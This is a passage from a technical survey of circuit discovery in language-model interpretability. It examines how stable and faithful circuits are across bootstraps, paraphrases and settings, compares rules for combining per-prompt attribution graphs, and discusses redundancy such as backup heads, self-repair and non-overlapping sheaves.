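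CEAP and EAP-IG were run on the same models and prompts, so CEAP's gain in stability must come from its scoring, and some of the variation between EAP-IG circuits must be due to the method. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL they did better on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges while the whole model responds to the input, whereas a faithfulness test holds the excluded edges fixed.

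### Drawing the prompts again

Researchers often have only one dataset, so they estimate sampling error with a bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some prompts occur several times and about 37% are missing. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each task and model, ran EAP-IG on every new dataset and measured the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They also tested newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts:

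| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
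| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. Only one of the eight bootstrap results meets this standard, the one for the agreement task in GPT-2 small. That result is probably trivial, because the circuit for that task usually had a single edge when they ran the same method with various settings.

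A fixed minimum is also hard to apply to very small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ by one edge have an overlap of 0.71, so they fail even though they are as similar as two different circuits of that size can be. Many of the circuits in the Llama models had fewer than 30 edges, which may partly explain why they seem less stable than those in GPT-2 small.

Some of the unstable circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for the two Llama models gave a different output from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts. Their instability is therefore only weak evidence that circuits that reproduce the behaviour well are also unstable.

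A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample, so it is surprising that the overlap was much lower with bootstrapping than with new datasets. Averaged over the five combinations that had all three tests, the overlap was 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The circuits from new datasets were also much more accurate on IOI, with an error of 15% instead of 66% in Llama-3.2-1B. This suggests that the experiments differed in more than how the prompts were drawn, perhaps in the size or content of the original datasets. Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise, but these numbers are not enough to show that.

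### Why paraphrases can seem harmless

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. This difference may explain why Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between paraphrased datasets, but Wu and colleagues found that circuits from two groups of agreement templates shared almost no edges.

Averaging can hide a complete split between two groups of prompts, because the average circuit contains the edges of both groups. A second dataset with the same mix gives the same circuit, so the overlap between datasets is 1, even though two prompts from different groups have an overlap of 0. The circuits from the paraphrased datasets could agree for this reason if each dataset contained a similar mix of sentence patterns.

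The two studies also covered different tasks. The near-zero overlap was for agreement, a task whose prompts were so simple that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase them. The paraphrases may also have kept the decisive words in the same positions, unlike the agreement templates.

Sampling error cannot explain the split between the two groups, because a circuit from one prompt isn't averaged over a sample. Random approximation error probably doesn't explain it either, since it should also have lowered the overlap within each group, and that overlap was substantial. The remaining possibilities are a real difference in the computation, a scoring error that depends on the template, and a difference in what the corrupted prompts change.

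### Changing the settings

Researchers can also get different circuits from the same prompts by changing how they score or prune the edges. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most central one. The lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three. Given their different sizes, the highest possible overlap was 0.36. Both circuits gave a different output from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better by that measure.

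One of these two circuits used activations from the corrupted prompts and ranked edges by their median score, while the other used average activations and ranked edges by their total score. Changing only the activations gave an overlap of 0.57, so most of the drop in overlap seems to come from using the median.

Ranking edges by total score can give a different order from ranking them by median when scores vary between prompts. For example, an edge that scores 10 on one of ten prompts and 0 on the rest has a higher total than an edge that scores 0.5 on all ten (10 against 5), but a lower median (0 against 0.5). Some of the disagreement between settings may therefore reflect real differences between prompts rather than estimation noise.

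The circuits drew on a narrower range of edges than such a low overlap suggests. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. But few of these appeared consistently, with 94 in at least 30% of the circuits and about 44 in at least half. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP to the output, appeared in 92% of them.

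Broader descriptions of a circuit also depend on the settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether pairs of reasonable analyses attributed a behaviour mainly to the same band of layers. Even when the two circuits were the same size, the band differed in 27% of pairs. For random circuits of matching size it differed in 38%, so the circuits carry some information about location, but much less than one would hope.

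That comparison with random circuits works only between circuits of the same size. With all sizes pooled and a more detailed description of each circuit, the random circuits looked more stable, disagreeing in 68% of pairs compared with 73% for the real ones. This happened because a random set of more than 1,000 edges touches all 156 components of GPT-2 small, so all large random circuits fit the same description.

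A graph of a single prompt has no sampling error, so the main concern is the choice of settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes one prompt's attribution graph at several thresholds and scores each edge by the share of pruned graphs that contain it. An edge that scores 1 survives every threshold tried, but it could score lower with other thresholds.

### What repeated runs show

The best way to judge whether two kinds of prompt have different circuits is to compare the overlap between them with the overlap between repeated runs on the same kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this in their copying task. For each level of token frequency, they generated three datasets with different tokens, each with 1,050 prompts for finding the circuit:

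| Model | Overlap within a frequency level | Overlap between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The overlap between common and rare tokens is 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 overlap between two runs with equally common tokens. Across the five models, 86% to 98% of the shortfall from perfect overlap occurs without any change in frequency. The rest is statistically clear but small.

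These circuits came from ACDC, which ablates edges one by one rather than estimating their effects from gradients, so circuits can be unstable even without gradient error. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. When two edges can replace each other, a slight difference in the data may decide which one stays.

Between 57% and 82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in all three runs, compared with only 1% to 2% of those found in just one condition. At least for copying, these results support Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that a stable core might exist despite the low overlap, because the Jaccard index counts a marginal edge as much as an essential one.

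Estimation noise accounts for nearly all of the variation in the token frequency comparison, but probably very little of it in the comparison between the two groups of agreement templates.

Larger datasets reduce the noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) studies transformers that classify images, and finds 20 circuits per class, each from a different random set of images. The average overlap between a class's circuits rose steadily as the sets grew from 8 to 128 images. With 128 images, 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of a class's circuits. Edges from attention heads were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the circuits. In the copying task, too, 75% to 93% of the edges found in only one condition involved attention.

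An edge can even seem to help in one sample and do harm in another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign for IOI in GPT-2 small. For multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, 6.5% did. They tried to remove such edges by keeping only those whose confidence interval lay clearly on one side of zero:

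$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

Here μ<sub>e</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of an edge's score over τ = 10 bootstrap datasets. The interval is too narrow to measure sampling error because the standard deviation over bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty of an average score. Dividing it by √τ would make any edge look certain with enough bootstraps. With a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the filter's interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.039 and excludes zero. Without the division, it would run from −0.039 to 0.079.

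The filter improved the score that rewards circuits for performing the task well. But on IOI, it increased the distance between the circuit and the full model from 0.04 to 0.10 in GPT-2 small and from 0.03 to 0.28 in the Qwen model. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance fell from 0.06 to 0.04. An edge with a stable score is more likely to be selected again, but a circuit of stable edges can still describe the model less well.

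*Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a search on many random subsamples of a dataset and certifies a decision to include or exclude a component only if a limited number of changes to the dataset could not alter that decision. Otherwise, it leaves the component undecided. The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset, so it doesn't correct systematic errors in the search method.

### Very poor scores on single prompts

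A circuit that is faithful on average can still have a terrible score on a single prompt, and Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly a result of how the score is calculated. Let *Q*<sub>G</sub> be the change in the full model's behaviour from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and *Q*<sub>C</sub> the same change in the circuit. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_G}\right|$$

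which is 0 for a perfect match. If the full model's change is 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.042, the gap is only 0.04 but *U* is 20. If the changes are 0.50 and 0.40, the gap is larger, at 0.10, but *U* is only 0.2.

They tested this on an agreement template in GPT-2 small, finding a separate circuit for each prompt so that averaging over prompts could not be the problem. Most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. Prompts with a small *Q*<sub>G</sub> tended to have the worst scores, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them.

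The worst prompt also shows that one score can mislead. Its circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with 31 edges, but about 80 at a larger size. A very small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence, and adding edges can destroy the match. Wu and colleagues also report the worst score at a given size or any larger one, so that a lucky match doesn't count as success.

Dividing by a small number makes any gap look large, but circuits for weak effects also omit a larger share of what produces the effect. When the model's response is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more, a pattern Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. Suppose the circuit's edges contribute 0.90 and the omitted edges 0.10 on a prompt with a strong effect, and 0.10 and 0.08 on a prompt with a weaker one. The circuit then omits 10%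 of the effect on the first prompt and 44% on the second, even though the omitted amount is smaller on the second.

The evidence for this account is a set of rank correlations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The correlations generally have the same sign for all three tasks, but many are not significant, especially where every circuit is already faithful. For greater-than, the absolute gap first rises with *Q*<sub>G</sub> and then falls, so Wu and colleagues excluded the strongest effects from that correlation.

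To keep weak prompts from dominating the result, they recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing:

$$U_{\text{pooled}} = \left|\frac{\sum_n (Q_G^n - Q_C^n)}{\sum_n Q_G^n}\right|$$

This also matches how most methods find a task circuit, since they average edge scores over prompts. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a circuit can get a perfect score without matching the model on any single prompt. Adding up the absolute gaps would avoid this and still give little weight to prompts on which the model barely responds.

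Some poor results on single prompts have causes other than the division. When Wu and colleagues used one agreement prompt's circuit on another prompt, the circuit reversed the model's preference, which no choice of denominator would explain. Reporting the raw gap next to the ratio makes it easy to distinguish such failures from harmless ones.

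## How can graphs from many prompts be combined into one circuit?

Researchers can combine graphs from many prompts by averaging each edge's score, counting how often each edge appears, choosing one typical graph, or sorting the prompts into groups first. These methods can produce quite different circuits from the same scores, mainly because they treat rare, weak and inconsistent edges differently. All of them require matching edges across prompts, so position-specific graphs first need a schema to align them.

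### Averaging, then cutting off

Suppose a task has ten prompts, six in family A and four in family B, and five edges have these scores:

| Edge | Score on A prompts | Score on B prompts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| e2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| e3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| e4 | 4.0 on one prompt, 0 on five | 0 | 0.40 |
| e5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

A two-edge circuit chosen by the edges' means contains e2 and e4. But e4 matters on only one prompt, and the circuit omits e1 and e5, the only edges that matter on every prompt.

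Averaging over more prompts dilutes a rare high score further. If ten more prompts were added in the same proportions and none gave e4 a high score, e4's mean would fall to 0.20. The two highest means would then be those of e2 and e3, which no prompt uses together.

Researchers can build the circuit backwards from the output, as Wu and Barez describe, by repeatedly adding a high-scoring edge that leads into a part already in the circuit. Every edge then lies on a path to the output. A simple cut-off can leave dead ends, because it can select a strong edge into a head whose outgoing edges are all too weak to be included.

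### Scores that cancel

Edge e5 has a mean of zero because it supports the right answer in family A and opposes it in family B. Ranking edges by absolute value does not help if the averaging comes first. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore take the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right| \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i|$$

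With this change, e5 scores 0.60, the highest of the five, and the top two are e5 and e2.

Kramár and colleagues use these scores to choose which parts to test by activation patching. Patching can discard a part that doesn't matter, but it never tests a part that scored too low to be chosen, so overestimating a part's effect is safer than underestimating it. However, Kramár and colleagues define a part's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which is still zero for e5. A researcher would have to look at the patching results for each family separately to see what e5 does.

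Taking absolute values first also favours noisy edges. Suppose an edge has no real effect, but its estimated score is 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half. Its average absolute score would be 0.50, which would rank it above e2. Adding more prompts would not correct this, though it would bring an ordinary average closer to zero. Comparing the two averages shows which edges change sign, and splitting the scores by family can then distinguish an edge like e5 from noise.

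Effects can also cancel within one prompt. Suppose a head raises the answer's score by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If a gradient method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values. This step has to come before combining prompts, because no rule for combining them can recover an effect missing from the individual scores.

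### Counting how often an edge appears

Another option is to prune each prompt's graph first and then count edges. If a graph keeps every edge with a score of at least 0.2 in either direction, all A graphs contain e1, e2 and e5, and one also contains e4. The B graphs contain e1, e3 and e5. The rules so far then give these circuits:

| Rule | Resulting circuit |
|---|---|
| Highest two means | e2, e4 |
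| Highest two means of absolute scores | e2, e5 |
| Union (in any graph) | e1, e2, e3, e4, e5 |
| Intersection (in every graph) | e1, e5 |
| Consensus (in at least half the graphs) | e1, e2, e5 |
| Consensus within each family | A: e1, e2, e5; B: e1, e3, e5 |

The union and the intersection both depend heavily on the number of prompts. An edge that appears by accident in 1% of graphs has a 63% chance of being in the union of 100 graphs. An edge that appears in 99% of graphs has a 37% chance of being in the intersection of 100, and almost no chance with 1,000.

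A consensus threshold avoids this problem, and Li and Subramani use one to define the task circuits behind their reuse figures. But the resulting circuit still depends on the mix of prompts. With four A prompts and six B prompts, it would contain e3 instead of e2, even though the model would work the same way.

Counting prevents one extreme score from deciding the result, but it ignores how much an edge matters once it passes the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.35 would remove e1 from every graph, even though it is the most consistent edge. Counting also does not show that e5 has opposite effects in the two families.

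The counted edges may not form a working circuit, either. Suppose edge e1 brings information to a head, which passes it on through e2 in family A and e3 in family B. The intersection contains e1 but not e2 or e3, so it lacks the edges that carry the information out of the head.

### Voting over random subsets of the data

*Certified Circuits* counts edges across circuits from random subsets of the dataset. The procedure is:

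1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability *p*.
2. Find a circuit from the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Include an edge if its share of the circuits is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The final circuit contains only the edges that the procedure includes. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude an edge is safe against up to *r* changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

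$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because any one prompt is rarely in a subset. A subset contains none of the *r* changed prompts with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>, so the changes can lower an edge's share by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>. An edge that starts above τ therefore keeps a majority if τ − (1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>) is at least 0.5. For IOI in GPT-2 small, τ is 0.90 and *p* is 0.95, which gives *r* = 9. Nine changes can lower a share of 0.90 only to 0.53.

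This argument guarantees only that an included edge keeps a majority. If its share fell to 0.53, rerunning the procedure on the changed dataset would leave the edge undecided, so the circuit could still change.

The subsets are also small. Each dataset has 100 prompts, so an IOI subset contains five on average. For greater-than, *p* is 0.99 and the average subset contains one prompt. About 37% of these subsets would be empty, so no edge could reach a share of 90% unless the search also returns that edge when given no data. Redrawing the empty subsets would solve this, but the formula does not account for it.

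With one prompt per subset, the vote is nearly the same as counting how many per-prompt graphs contain each edge. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 would include e1 and e5, exclude e4 and leave e2 and e3 undecided. Larger subsets would usually contain prompts from both families, so the procedure might reliably include both e2 and e3. The guarantee is about stability when the data change, so it does not rule out a stable circuit that mixes two mechanisms.

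In GPT-2 small, certified circuits gave the right answer to every IOI test prompt with 12.9% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30%. For greater-than, the figures were 1% and 4%. These differences may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported the certification settings that did best on each test. On harder IOI prompts with distracting text, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model. The certified circuit has useful parts, but its accuracy is 12 points higher than the model's, so it does not closely describe what the model does on those prompts.

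### Choosing the most central graph

Franco and colleagues avoid merging graphs altogether. After sorting their IOI graphs into families, they choose a representative circuit for each family, the graph with the smallest average distance to the others:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C_i}\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(1 - J(C_i, C_j)\bigr)$$

Here *J* is the Jaccard index and *n* is the number of graphs in the family. The result is a graph that the tracing method produced for one prompt, so its routes are intact and it cannot combine edges that never occur together.

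Intact routes let a reader follow a mechanism from start to finish. In the representative BABA prompt, Jack gives a basketball to Kelly. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L8H6 writes the same signal at the final "to". L9H9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. A list of the most common edges would not show that these signals occur together on one prompt.

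The disadvantage is that a single graph also contains whatever is peculiar to its prompt. In GPT-2 small, the two representative prompts differ in wording as well as name order. The ABBA prompt is one sentence that begins with "While", and the BABA prompt is two sentences, the first beginning with "Then". The difference in wording probably matters little, since wording did not clearly divide the graphs in that model. But Franco and colleagues choose the representative by its components and then compare the signals, and a graph with typical components can have unusual signals. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with several central graphs from each family.

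### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested their warning that averaging can merge two mechanisms into one faithful circuit by deliberately mixing tasks. In one experiment, half the prompts were additions and half were entity-binding prompts about objects in boxes. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on each task separately:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
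|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two. Rai and colleagues found that 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the single-task circuits across the task pairs, models and scoring methods they tried.

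The single-task circuits seem to contain many unnecessary edges. All three circuits keep the same share of the model's edges, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of those in the arithmetic circuit. Yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges apparently has room for the important parts of both mechanisms, which makes a mixture hard to notice. A smaller circuit might reveal the mixture, because edges needed for one task would displace edges needed for the other.

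The experiment doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain several mechanisms, since Rai and colleagues chose two tasks that they already knew to be different.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups first and then finding a separate circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version groups prompts automatically by their edge scores:

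1. Score every edge on every prompt, which gives each prompt a list of about 30,000 numbers in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Give these edges the value 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
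4. Use *k*-means clustering to divide the prompts into *k* groups, so that prompts are close to the average of their own group.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Without the second step, *k*-means with two groups would put the prompt with the score of 4.0 in one group and all the other A and B prompts in the second. After the scores become ones and zeros, that prompt differs from the other A prompts only at e4 but from the B prompts in three places, so the method separates the two families correctly.

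Averaging can still mislead after the prompts are grouped. Within family A, the mean of e4 rises from 0.40 to 0.67 because the average covers fewer prompts, and e2 and e4 still have the two highest means. In B, e3 and e5 have the largest means in absolute value. Averaging within groups recovers the edges that only B uses, but it gives the unusual A prompt even more influence. Counting edges within each group would avoid this problem.

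The clustering method easily separated different tasks. Rai and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with a dataset that mixed three versions of IOI with three versions of sequence completion. The method divided the prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits from sequence-completion groups were highly faithful on that task and had close to zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. When they divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks. But the method produced seven groups for two tasks, so the number of groups is not a count of mechanisms.

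Within a single task, the results were mixed. The clearest test used seven pairs of versions whose circuits failed on each other's prompts, and the method put the two versions in different groups in all seven cases. For IOI, every prompt was in a group dominated by one version. For entity binding, 87% to 99% of prompts were, compared with 50% for random groups.

The circuits from these groups were less distinct than the groups themselves. In four of the seven cases, different circuits clearly explained different versions, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, clustering was not consistently better than random division.

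Some of those pairs may have no difference to find. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of versions, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know. When they used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number instead, these smaller datasets were divided into too many groups. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right given these results. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, so it is unclear which circuit should explain that prompt.

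### Consensus in feature graphs

*CIRCUS* prunes one prompt's attribution graph, made of learned features, at several combinations of node and edge thresholds, then applies the consensus rule to the resulting graphs. It does not combine graphs from different prompts.

If every pruning setting is stricter than the last, the smallest graph lies inside all the others, so the consensus is just that graph. To avoid this, *CIRCUS* crosses the node and edge thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another keeps many nodes but few edges. With nine such settings, the consensus was identical to one of the pruned graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

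The consensus contains the edges that survive every setting, and it is about 40 times smaller than the union. It reportedly retains 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma. But on 13 of the 50 prompts, the same number of edges drawn at random from the union retained more weight than the consensus. These results are hard to reconcile, because a random fortieth of the union should hold only about a fortieth of its weight.

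The patching results are more convincing. On 20 prompts, the researcher replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Replacing every node in the union moved it by 34.2, so the much smaller consensus accounts for 57% of that effect.

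*CIRCUS* labels edges as "core" if they survive every setting, "contingent" if they survive at least half and "noise" if they survive fewer. These labels would be misleading for graphs from different prompts. In the earlier example, e3 appears in 40% of the graphs and would count as noise, although every B prompt depends on it.

### Matching features with probe prompts

Combining feature graphs from different prompts also requires matching the features that do the same job. Researchers usually sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates this step. Its method uses four or five other prompts, called probes, to find out what the features in one prompt's graph respond to, but it doesn't merge graphs from many prompts.

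One of their graphs comes from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". A language model writes probes about related ideas, such as a sentence that describes Dallas as a major city in Texas. The researchers then record where each feature is most active in every probe and use fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

- It detects one particular word, such as "Texas".
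- It detects a small family of related words.
- It responds broadly to a relationship or context.
- It promotes a word that is about to come.

The original prompt alone can give a misleading picture of a feature's role. For example, one feature seems to detect the word "is" on the original prompt, but on the probes it also responds to "the" and "as", mainly when "capital" comes next, so its role is to promote "capital". Features with the same role and the same associated word form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, 458 of 1,182 features ended up in eight supernodes, while a human annotator had sorted 21 features into five.

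Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital, then checked whether the model answered "Saint Paul". They compared this with changing equally many random features, and with changing the most influential features regardless of their group:

| Task | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
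|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes are clearly more than random collections of important features. But each success rate counts the best result from several combinations of supernodes and intervention strengths, so no single setting works this often. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 other states and the human groups for 38. All four tasks require two steps of factual recall, and the researchers tested only one model, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on other tasks or models.

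Supernodes correspond across prompts even when their features do not. For example, "Texas" in one graph and "Minnesota" in another both represent the state that links the city to the capital, and the interventions rely on that match. To combine graphs, researchers could therefore count supernodes by function, just as they count heads.

In an early example, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*) used a language model to group features based on their descriptions. The model found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as the state, on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. But it may group weakly related features under "Texas" because it has learned that Dallas is in Texas, which would make the step look more consistent than it is. Repeating interventions like Birardi and Paulo's on all 100 prompts would show how often the group affects the answer.

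## Can the same prompts be explained by more than one circuit?

Two prompts may use different circuits, as ABBA and BABA prompts seem to in GPT-2 small. Several circuits may also pass the same tests on one fixed set of prompts. Two searches could then return different circuits even though the model did the same thing both times. Averaging hides both possibilities because, as Rai and colleagues note, the usual procedure always returns a single circuit.

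### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is perfectly faithful without the other, so a faithfulness test cannot reveal that one is missing. They therefore proposed a test of completeness, which removes the same heads *K* from the circuit *C* and the full model *M* and compares the average logit differences *F*:

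$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

If the circuit *C* contains only one of the two copies, removing that copy from both *C* and the model leaves *C* with neither copy, while the model still has the other. The IOI circuit did well in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the set that gave the highest incompleteness found a value of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

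The heads that take over when the name movers are ablated are a real example of redundancy. Wang and colleagues studied eight of these backup heads in the intact model. Four already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended equally to both names or favoured the repeated one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

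Self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer added more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower this logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logit.

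Ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit might lower the logit by only 0.3, because other parts of the model can compensate. The layer would then appear more important in a graph based on contributions in the intact model than in one based on ablation. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether to attribute the answer to the layer that normally produces it or to the parts that can replace that layer.

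### Which interchangeable edge does a search keep?

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of redundancy as an OR gate. Suppose component B works if it receives a signal from either A1 or A2. If a search corrupts A1's signal first, B still works because of A2, so the search removes A1. B then depends on A2, so the search keeps A2. If the search tests A2 first, it keeps A1 instead.

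Restoring one clean signal at a time to the corrupted run reveals both edges, since either signal alone is enough to make B work. But this approach can miss AND gates, where B needs both signals. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combined the two directions and tested the method on IOI, greater-than and agreement in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits of the same size, but removing them did more damage, and repeated searches found more similar circuits. The OR gates for IOI almost always connected heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

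The circuit ACDC finds can depend heavily on the order in which it tests edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI several times with the same threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. When they replaced removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 (49%) appeared in every run. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 (14%) appeared in every run.

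### All the circuits in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways that matched the neurons' activations.

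Widening a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. These opposing effects make it hard to extrapolate to language models, which are much larger but also learn far more tasks.

XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four input combinations. The search did not require circuits to be minimal either, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do nothing. The different interpretations of a single circuit are a more serious problem, because removing unnecessary connections would not show which one is correct. This matters if the aim is to find out which algorithm the network uses, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not if the explanation only has to predict or control the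 network's behaviour.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits with few edges in common. They mostly looked for *sheaves*, subgraphs that must perform the task with every other edge set to zero. The test for an ordinary circuit is usually easier, because averages or activations from a corrupted prompt replace the missing parts and still supply some information.

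Their method gives each edge *e* an adjustable value ℓ<sub>e</sub> that determines how likely the search is to keep it. The search favours sheaves that do the task, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. To these three goals, the researchers add a weighted penalty for overlap:

$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(\ell_e)$$

Here *E* is the set of all edges, *R* contains the edges of an earlier sheaf, and σ(ℓ<sub>e</sub>) is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep edge *e*. The search can reuse an edge from *R* only if the edge's benefit outweighs the penalty.

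For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two sheaves. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name gets a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
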